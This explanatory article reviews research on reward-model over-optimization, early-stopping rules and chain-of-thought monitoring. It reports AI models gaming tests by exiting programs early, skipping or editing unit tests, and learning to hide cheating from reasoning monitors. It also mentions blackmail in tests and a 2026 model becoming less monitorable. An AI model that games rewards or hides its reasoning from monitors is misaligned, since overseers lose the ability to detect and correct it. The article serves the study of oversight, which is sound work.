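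No single leaderboard took its place. In a post on the site the next day, burtenshaw recommended a range of specialist leaderboards run by others, starting with Chatbot Arena. In February 2026, Hugging Face began letting each benchmark host its own leaderboard, which collects scores from model pages. Users can also submit their own test results, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the system records the history of each submission. This makes scores easier to trace, but no single organisation now tests every model in the same way.

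Small developers lost free, independent feedback. One of them, Quazim0t0, whose model had reached 112th place, wrote that the leaderboard had provided "a lot of incentive and information to make better models" and asked how else to test models.

### Did the pressure fall or move?

Companies that drop a benchmark still have the same reasons to want to be first. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) pointed out that a high leaderboard rank was worth real money, especially from investors. A company that stops reporting one coding score still has to persuade customers that its model writes good code, and will usually cite another score.

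The events of 2026 suggest that most of the pressure to optimize moved to other benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose quickly, and some models passed its tests by copying. The leading scores on DeepSWE were soon close together too. In OpenAI's September table, four of the six models were within 1.4 percentage points of one another. The software company Vellum says DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so that gap is less than two tasks.

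But scores can also rise because models get better at programming, and the rise on Pro began before OpenAI recommended it. OpenAI's own scores on Pro rose only from 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 58.6% for GPT-5.5. To separate real progress from gaming, someone would have had to write a hidden replica of Pro, as researchers did for GSM8K, and test successive models on both.

### Broken measures and sound ones

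OpenAI retired Verified because the benchmark was broken, and it would have learned little about its newest models even if it had kept computing the scores privately. Wales, by contrast, dropped its league tables to relieve pressure on schools, which could still learn from their exam results. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the evaluator would still want the number if nobody competed on it.

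San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, contamination, marking errors and tasks that no longer matter. All seven are defects in what the benchmark can measure. The list omits a reason to suspend a sound benchmark, which is that it might lead developers to neglect something more important.

The remedies also differ. A broken benchmark needs repair or replacement. OpenAI could have removed the 82 faulty tasks from Verified, but models would still have remembered answers to some of the other 418. If a benchmark is sound but developers concentrate on it too much, a new public ranking only shifts their attention to a benchmark that may have been checked less carefully. Solving that problem would require lower stakes or a successor that developers cannot see.

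OpenAI has called for more benchmarks with privately written tasks, and it reported scores on its internal database tasks when it launched GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI can still tune its models to these tasks, and outsiders can't audit them the way OpenAI audited Verified and Pro.

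## Stopping training before a proxy reward is over-optimized

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified only after its scores no longer measured programming ability. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning can try to end training earlier, while the reward is still a good guide to the behavior they want. The algorithm would fit the model to the reward even if the reward were hidden from the model, so the developer can instead limit how long the algorithm uses it.

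### How a reward model goes wrong

No simple program can check whether medical advice or a short story is good, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

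The reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If people preferred the longer answer in every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then makes the answers longer than any that people judged, and the score keeps rising after the extra length stops helping.

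Random errors in the score would not alone make quality fall. If quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a fixed fraction of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality, as with the leads of Chatbot Arena variants, so quality grows more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only if the errors change as the answers change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training.

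### The withheld gold model

Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for them. They called it the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, or weights. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
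3. They optimized the language model's answers against a proxy.
4. The gold model scored the results, and nothing in the optimization used those scores.

The gold model had therefore taught the proxies, but the language model never trained on its scores directly.

Gao and colleagues optimized with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and picks whichever of its n answers the proxy scores highest. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers from where they started. This takes the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become and averages it over the answers now given. If every answer now given is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n it is always log n − (n − 1)/n.

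With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the average gold score, counting the starting model as zero:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. At the peak the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Some invented coefficients show what this means:

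| Method | α | β | d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | d at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.4 |

In the first row, the peak is at a d of 5, which is a divergence of 25 nats. Nobody would ever reach it, because that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. In the second row, the peak comes at about 148 samples, and a third of the gain is lost by 60,000 samples.

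The reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to β. If a developer estimates β at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, they will stop at a d of 4.5 instead of 2.7 and lose 18% of the best achievable gain. If they estimate β at 0.5 when it is really 0.4, they will lose 9%, so stopping too soon is the smaller error in this example.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula's coefficient β was smaller for larger proxies, so they could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

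The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits results from methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well.

### Limits on divergence

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, the penalty never produced a better gold score at a given distance. It only made training settle sooner, so it worked much like early stopping, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, stopping training when a detector found reward hacking worked better than using such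 a penalty.

Keeping the divergence small doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier proof about rewards with heavy tails, meaning that extremely high scores are not vanishingly rare. The proof shows that a model can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at a small divergence while its true reward stays low. The model only has to produce slightly more of the few answers that the proxy vastly overrates.

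How much divergence a proxy can bear also depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best possible gain grows in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence, and 500 times as many raises the ceiling by about 40%.

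The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores and log M explained 99.0%, while √M explained only 80.3%. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers but did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, so the rule remains untested for that kind of training.

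Developers can also pause training periodically, collect comparisons of the new answers, and build a new reward model to replace the old one before continuing. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, Gao's formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by βd·log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. In the last row of the table, three rounds would add 1.5 to a score of 1.4. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the approach with a simulated gold standard and found that over-optimization shrank from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, which roughly matches the formula because a logarithm also flattens.

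### Karwowski's stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop training that doesn't require measuring the true reward. The rule needs only a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

They describe a policy (a complete strategy for acting) by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is.

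Training starts inside the gem and heads in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Each new face turns it further from the proxy's direction. After one of these turns, true reward may begin to fall even though the proxy is still rising.

Under this rule, training should stop before the first step in which the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved is less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate. This threshold comes from the worst case, where the true reward is at an angle θ to the proxy, on the side away from the path. When the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate, and the true reward is at an angle φ + θ to the path. The true reward starts to fall when φ + θ passes 90°, which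 is exactly when cos φ drops below sin θ.

Suppose three successive steps would raise the proxy at 100%, 80% and 40% of the fastest rate. If θ could be as much as 30°, the threshold is sin 30°, or 50%, so training should stop after the second step. If θ is at most 10°, the threshold is about 17%, and all three steps are safe.

If θ is in fact an upper limit, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the rate of gain also declines steadily, as it does when training always takes the steepest route, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as not stopping.

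Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the other 80.7% of experiments, training to the end did no harm, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. The rule suits cases where a fall would be far worse than a missed gain.

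It is also hard to apply to a language model. The situations are all the texts the model might be continuing, so there are too many coordinates to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples, but expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about limiting an agent's capabilities instead of its training. It proves that an imperfect proxy can improve on present performance if the agent is weak enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contained an astronomical amount of information. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

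### The same rise and fall on newer models

Experiments in 2026 found the pattern in a newer kind of reward based on rubrics. For each prompt, developers write a rubric listing what a good answer should do. A judge model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items it satisfies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They kept three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, out of training. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit, and later they rejected 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the researchers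 trained with a more accurate judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Their withheld gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, so they ran it only every 20 steps. On medical questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

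Yang and colleagues then tried withholding part of the reward by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the items in each rubric at each training step. They used the same selection for every answer to a given prompt. This doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single item. They suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts.

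| Questions | Items ignored | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Random withholding reduced the decline but barely raised the peak. On science questions, it added 7 points late in training, whereas keeping the ordinary model's best checkpoint would have saved 17. A developer who can use the gold judge to find the peak therefore gains more from stopping there. Withholding helps most when nobody knows where the peak is. Withholding too many items can also hurt, and on medical questions, ignoring 60% of them did slightly worse than ignoring none.

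Quality doesn't always fall within a normal training run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using small judges that learned from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. In one run, the gold judge's rating of the model rose to 803 points, on a scale like Chatbot Arena's, and then fell to 501. But the six strongest set-ups all peaked in about the last 40 of roughly 460 steps, so stopping early would have helped them little.

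The same study gives a reason not to rely on a reward model's accuracy measured before it is used for training. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained with the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

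### Finding the peak in practice

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or just before the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem.

Held-out scores are noisy, and a peak is visible only after it has passed. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving the model at every check, stopping after two consecutive falls in the held-out score, and going back to the best saved version. In a simulated computing service running many training jobs, only some of which over-optimized, the rule caught 99% of the over-optimized jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every job at a fixed point wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs. Waiting for the training loss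 to level off missed more than 60% of the over-optimized jobs.

These figures come from invented curves that either rose steadily or followed Gao's pattern, so real runs could be harder to tell apart. On a flat stretch where the score varies only by chance, it has a one in six chance of falling twice across any three consecutive checks. More frequent checks also saved more computing in the simulation. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, compared with less than 1% when checking after every 30%.

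Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric rewards, the likelihoods with and without the rubric converge. With the weak training judge, they stopped converging partway through training. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' score peaked. That is a wide margin when quality may peak at step 200, but the calculation is much cheaper than using three frontier models as judges.

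### Delaying the reward

Early stopping limits how long a model trains on a reward. A developer can also delay the reward so that it reflects an answer's consequences as well as how the answer looked. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with AI models acting as consultants. Raters usually score advice immediately, which rewards a consultant for sounding helpful. In the new method, raters first see a simulation of what happened after the customer took the advice. Across three consulting tasks and experiments with people, customers ended up better off than under immediate rating and remained satisfied.

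The delayed score still reaches the training algorithm, unlike a withheld exam mark. The gain therefore comes from a better proxy and depends on how realistic the simulation is. A model could in principle learn to give advice that turns out well only in the simulator. The paper notes that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, long-term consequences.

### Pressure on the second measure

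Every practical way of choosing a stopping point relies on some measure besides the proxy reward. Estimating α and β for Gao's curves requires gold scores. Karwowski's rule requires a limit on θ, which a developer might estimate by asking experts to judge some of the results. Picking the version with the best gold score favours versions that the gold judge overrates as well as versions that are truly better.

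Using the gold judge only to choose a stopping point applies little optimization pressure. A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 gives 30 versions to choose from, so the choice conveys at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information from the judge. Using the judge as the reward would give training a score for every answer in every step. Noise in the scores also has little effect, since the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will, on average, score only about 1.5 standard errors above its true quality.

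However, developers rarely choose only once. They try new data, settings and reward models, and keep whatever scores best on the same held-out measure, much as Kaggle contestants do with a public leaderboard. With 20 runs to choose from, luck's contribution to the best score rises to about 2.7 standard errors. Scoring the chosen model again on fresh prompts would remove that contribution, but not any bias in the judge.

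Raychev's experiments with story-writing models suggest that the bias can matter. In one set-up, 94% of the stories began with the same line at the point with the highest gold rating. The models had trained on judges that learned from the gold judge, so the repetition could have come from training as much as from selection. When a different judge compared stories from the best versions of two competing set-ups, it preferred the gold judge's favourites in 42 of 80 cases, hardly better than chance.

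A second measure can also miss the same flaws as the reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the more accurate judge, the three withheld judges, using the same kind of rubric, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. A developer who watched only the rubric scores would have seen no reason to stop training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content.

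Replacing the gold judge with people would not fully solve this, because people sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted, as Gao and colleagues point out. A developer can keep a third measure for one final check. The same precaution applies when a monitor is kept out of the reward but helps decide which model to release. If the model fails the final check and the developer retrains it until it passes, the third measure is influencing training too.

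## Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

Besides stopping training early, developers can keep a measure out of the reward throughout training. Many try to do this with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another language model, checks this text for signs of misbehaviour, but developers never feed its results to the training algorithm. This is the strictest form of withholding, since they have the measure and withhold it only from the optimizer.

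A model's reasoning is worth reading because developers usually reward only the result. Reasoning earns reward by leading to a better answer, so nothing directly discourages a model from writing out a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares such reasoning to private human thought, which nobody punishes.

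OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only the actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. The main exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Penalising a model for the cheating a monitor finds can teach it to evade the monitor instead of to stop cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 190 of them. The developer then penalises every attempt the monitor flags, and the flags fall to five. The model may now be cheating five times, or it may be cheating 100 times while the monitor misses 95. The penalty is the same in both cases, and the second earns more reward if cheating is easier than honest work. The developer can't tell which has happened,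 because it relied on the monitor to detect cheating. The blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this argument into a rule that developers should train on the result and never on the signal that reveals misbehaviour.

### Baker and colleagues' coding experiments

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested both uses of a monitor at OpenAI. They first used one to watch the training of the company's most advanced model at the time, which had to change code so that it passed unit tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker programmer than the model it watched, and it was instructed to look for cheating.

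During training, the model found two ways to pass without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both spread to nearly every training task. A simple text search could find them afterwards, so the researchers could check how many cases the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
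|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the model's reasoning cut the share of cases the monitor missed from 40% to 5%. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, and the early exits at about the same time. The researchers then fixed the flaws in the tasks, and both kinds of cheating quickly collapsed. These figures cover only two widespread and easily recognised forms of cheating, so they don't show how many rarer forms the monitor missed.

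For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks that they deliberately left open to one kind of cheating. The model could edit the unit tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure did not depend on the monitor, which in this experiment read only the model's reasoning.

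When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost all of this cheating. A second copy earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. This copy produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that cheating had almost stopped.

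Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject flagged solutions. Each model could make up to 32 attempts at a task, and the first one that passed the monitor counted. Early in training, the copy trained on the monitor's verdict produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary model and didn't cheat more. From about a quarter of the way through, cheating became more and more common among the monitor-trained copy's accepted solutions but stayed rare among the ordinary model's. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary model often failed to produce any solution that the monitor would accept.

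A developer who could measure cheating independently could stop training before the harm began, as with an over-optimized reward model. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will often lack such a measure on harder tasks, and suggest keeping the reasoning out of the reward even if that makes models somewhat less capable or more expensive. Their result may exaggerate the danger for complicated cheating, which a model may be unable to carry out without reasoning about it openly. A monitor that also read the model's actions would have caught some of the edited tests.

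### Anthropic's accidental exposure

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward requires every part of a large training system to exclude it. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

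Anthropic doesn't know whether this error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete an assigned side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. A second test of the same ability showed no clear change. The rise is weak evidence that the error caused damage, because Opus 4.6 had been through the same faulty training and Mythos Preview was also more capable.

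*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, counts three incidents. It notes that a separate error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

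Redwood thinks a person who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier, smaller error. To catch an error that small, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

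Redwood was mainly worried about what the lapses revealed about Anthropic's procedures. It did not consider the affected models very dangerous, and it noted that Anthropic's safety case relied little on reading their reasoning. But a company that later depends on monitoring a model's reasoning will need to know that the model was not trained against that monitoring.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

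The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that it had made a similar mistake. Some of the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning had been able to read the reasoning behind those answers. The models trained with these graders included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

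OpenAI shared its investigation with Redwood before publishing it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI made three kinds of check:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards.
- It tracked a monitorability score, which summarises how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
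- It deliberately graded reasoning in further experiments. All but one involved more affected episodes than any of the released models, and they did not substantially change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage, and Redwood mostly agreed. Redwood's reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about releasing the models.

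The remaining doubt is whether training suppressed rare but important statements. Suppose a model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those episodes. With 1.5% of all episodes affected, that would be about 15 in every million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the average reward and the monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

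Comparing graders can't rule out a small effect either. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning. If the whole training run covered ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens. Almost no study of how quickly monitoring breaks down has used that much reinforcement learning.

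Redwood added that the evidence would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Even in the bad scenario, it expected monitors to keep catching most harmful actions, but there would be less evidence about the model's goals when it wasn't acting on them.

### Spillover from penalties on outputs

Penalising a model's outputs can change its reasoning, even if the developer keeps the reasoning out of the reward completely. This effect, called feedback spillover, has two causes. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may also avoid it in its reasoning. Second, each output depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede harmless-looking answers, rewarding those answers reinforces that reasoning.

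Researchers tested this on small Qwen models in three settings. In one, a model could reliably solve the task only by reading the answer in the program that checked it. The researchers penalised any mention of the program in the output, and a monitor that didn't affect the reward looked for mentions in the reasoning. The model still solved almost every task, but the monitor's detection rate fell to about zero. When a language model judged the output, rather than a search for one word, the detection rate fell from about 17% to 6%.

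One remedy uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that a penalty on the output does not adjust the weights that produce the reasoning. Another removes the part of the training update that reinforces reasoning for leading to an output with a lower penalty. Together, the remedies raised detection on the program-checking task to about 85% with the word search and 21% with the judge, without reducing the reward. They also worked fairly well on an algebra task, where detection rose from nearly zero to about 26%. On a third task, in which the models received hints to the answers, the remedies preserved detection, but the models earned almost no reward.

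A flawed output reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even without a penalty on that reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to earn the reward, but their reasoning was mostly about the instructions in the prompt. A monitor flagged only 18% of the violations on average. The prompts had never mentioned the reward, and nothing had penalised the models for discussing it.

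Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to describe the reward to the model. Another language model reads attempts that received different rewards and infers what leads to a higher reward. The researchers then add its description to the prompt during training. This raised two measures of monitor performance by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. The method makes a bad reward easier to see in the model's reasoning, but the developer still has to correct the reward.

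Limiting how far training can move a model may also affect whether its reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared a run that used such a limit, a Kullback–Leibler penalty, with one that did not. Both models learned to cheat, but only the model trained without the penalty had reasoning that matched its actions. They compared only two runs, so the difference could have other causes.

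OpenAI found in 2025 that monitorability did not materially decline during two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. In September 2026, however, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. OpenAI said the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Keeping a monitor out of the reward can't ensure that a model keeps writing out reasoning it no longer needs to write.

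### The case for training on the signal

When a monitor's verdict is withheld from the reward, the reward can keep reinforcing cheating that the monitor has caught. In Baker's second experiment, the model trained without the verdict in its reward cheated more throughout. The researchers could have fixed those tasks by preventing edits to the tests, but many kinds of misbehaviour have no such simple cause.

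Anthropic corrects subtle problems only after it has worked out what caused them, and it openly accepts the resulting delay. When it found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, it took several months to develop a remedy. It has deliberately left other behaviour uncorrected, including a tendency to report users' wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not done the analysis that a careful correction would require.

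Rewarding the reasoning doesn't always make it less informative. In experiments on two tasks, monitoring failed when reasoning that scored well could not also describe the work that earned the task reward, but it kept working when the same text could do both. Penalizing mentions of cheating creates a conflict if cheating earns the task reward. Rewarding capital letters does not, because a model can describe cheating in capitals. This may explain why some experiments that rewarded reasoning found no damage.

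Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), go further and reward reasoning for being informative. For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts. Each attempt earns a bonus based on

log p(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average p(answer | each attempt's reasoning)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Suppose there are only four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the score would be zero. The bonus therefore favours reasoning that helps predict what the model will do, without specifying any behaviour to look for.

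They tested the bonus on programming, mathematics and the translation of theorems into a formal language, each with a flaw that made cheating possible. When they included a monitor's verdict in the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell on all three tasks, much as Baker's results would suggest. Adding the bonus largely prevented the fall. Cheating disappeared during training on the programming task and never became established on the mathematics task. In translation, it became less common but continued.

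A judge also rated how completely the reasoning covered the steps leading to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the programming task, the rating was 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 with the monitor's verdict added, and 2.6 with both the verdict and the bonus added. Adding the verdict raised the rating but made the monitor less accurate, so reasoning can look more complete while becoming less useful for detecting cheating.

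The bonus is a proxy that a model could game. Anwar and colleagues told a larger model how the bonus worked and how to exploit it, and found explicit attempts to exploit it in only 1.1% of cases. However, the share of reasoning texts that stated the final answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26%. That share reached 55% when they told the model only that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. Repeating the answer makes reasoning more predictive without explaining anything. Even so, the judge's ratings of the reasoning changed little.

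A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar objective to a small model that already cheated on most programming tasks and that a monitor almost never caught. The new training used no feedback from a monitor. In one version, a limit discouraged the model from changing which answers followed from a given piece of reasoning.

| Model | Attempts that cheat | Genuine passes | Cheating caught | False alarms |
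|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Without the limit, it missed less but also flagged a fifth of the attempts that involved no cheating.

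These results weaken the claim that any pressure on reasoning must ruin it, but they don't overturn the reason for keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward. The follow-up kept the verdict out, and the first study needed an extra objective to undo the harm the verdict caused. Both studies also relied on tasks where the researchers could identify cheating independently. A developer who used the method on a frontier model would need some tasks like these to find out whether it had worked.

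### Choosing between training runs

A monitor that never enters the reward can still influence training through the people who read its reports. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to decide which flaws to fix, and they recognised that this puts slight pressure on the reasoning. Suppose a model can cheat on 100 tasks and the monitor notices it on 95. If the developer repairs those 95, cheating falls by 95%, but the monitor will miss all the cheating that is left, and further training can reinforce it. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this, and the repairs were clearly worth making.

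Choosing which model to release creates a similar problem. Suppose two training runs produce models that each cheat on 10% of tasks. The monitor catches 90% of the first model's cheating and 20% of the second's, so it flags the first model on 9% of tasks and the second on 2%. A developer who picks the model with fewer flags will release the one that is harder to monitor.

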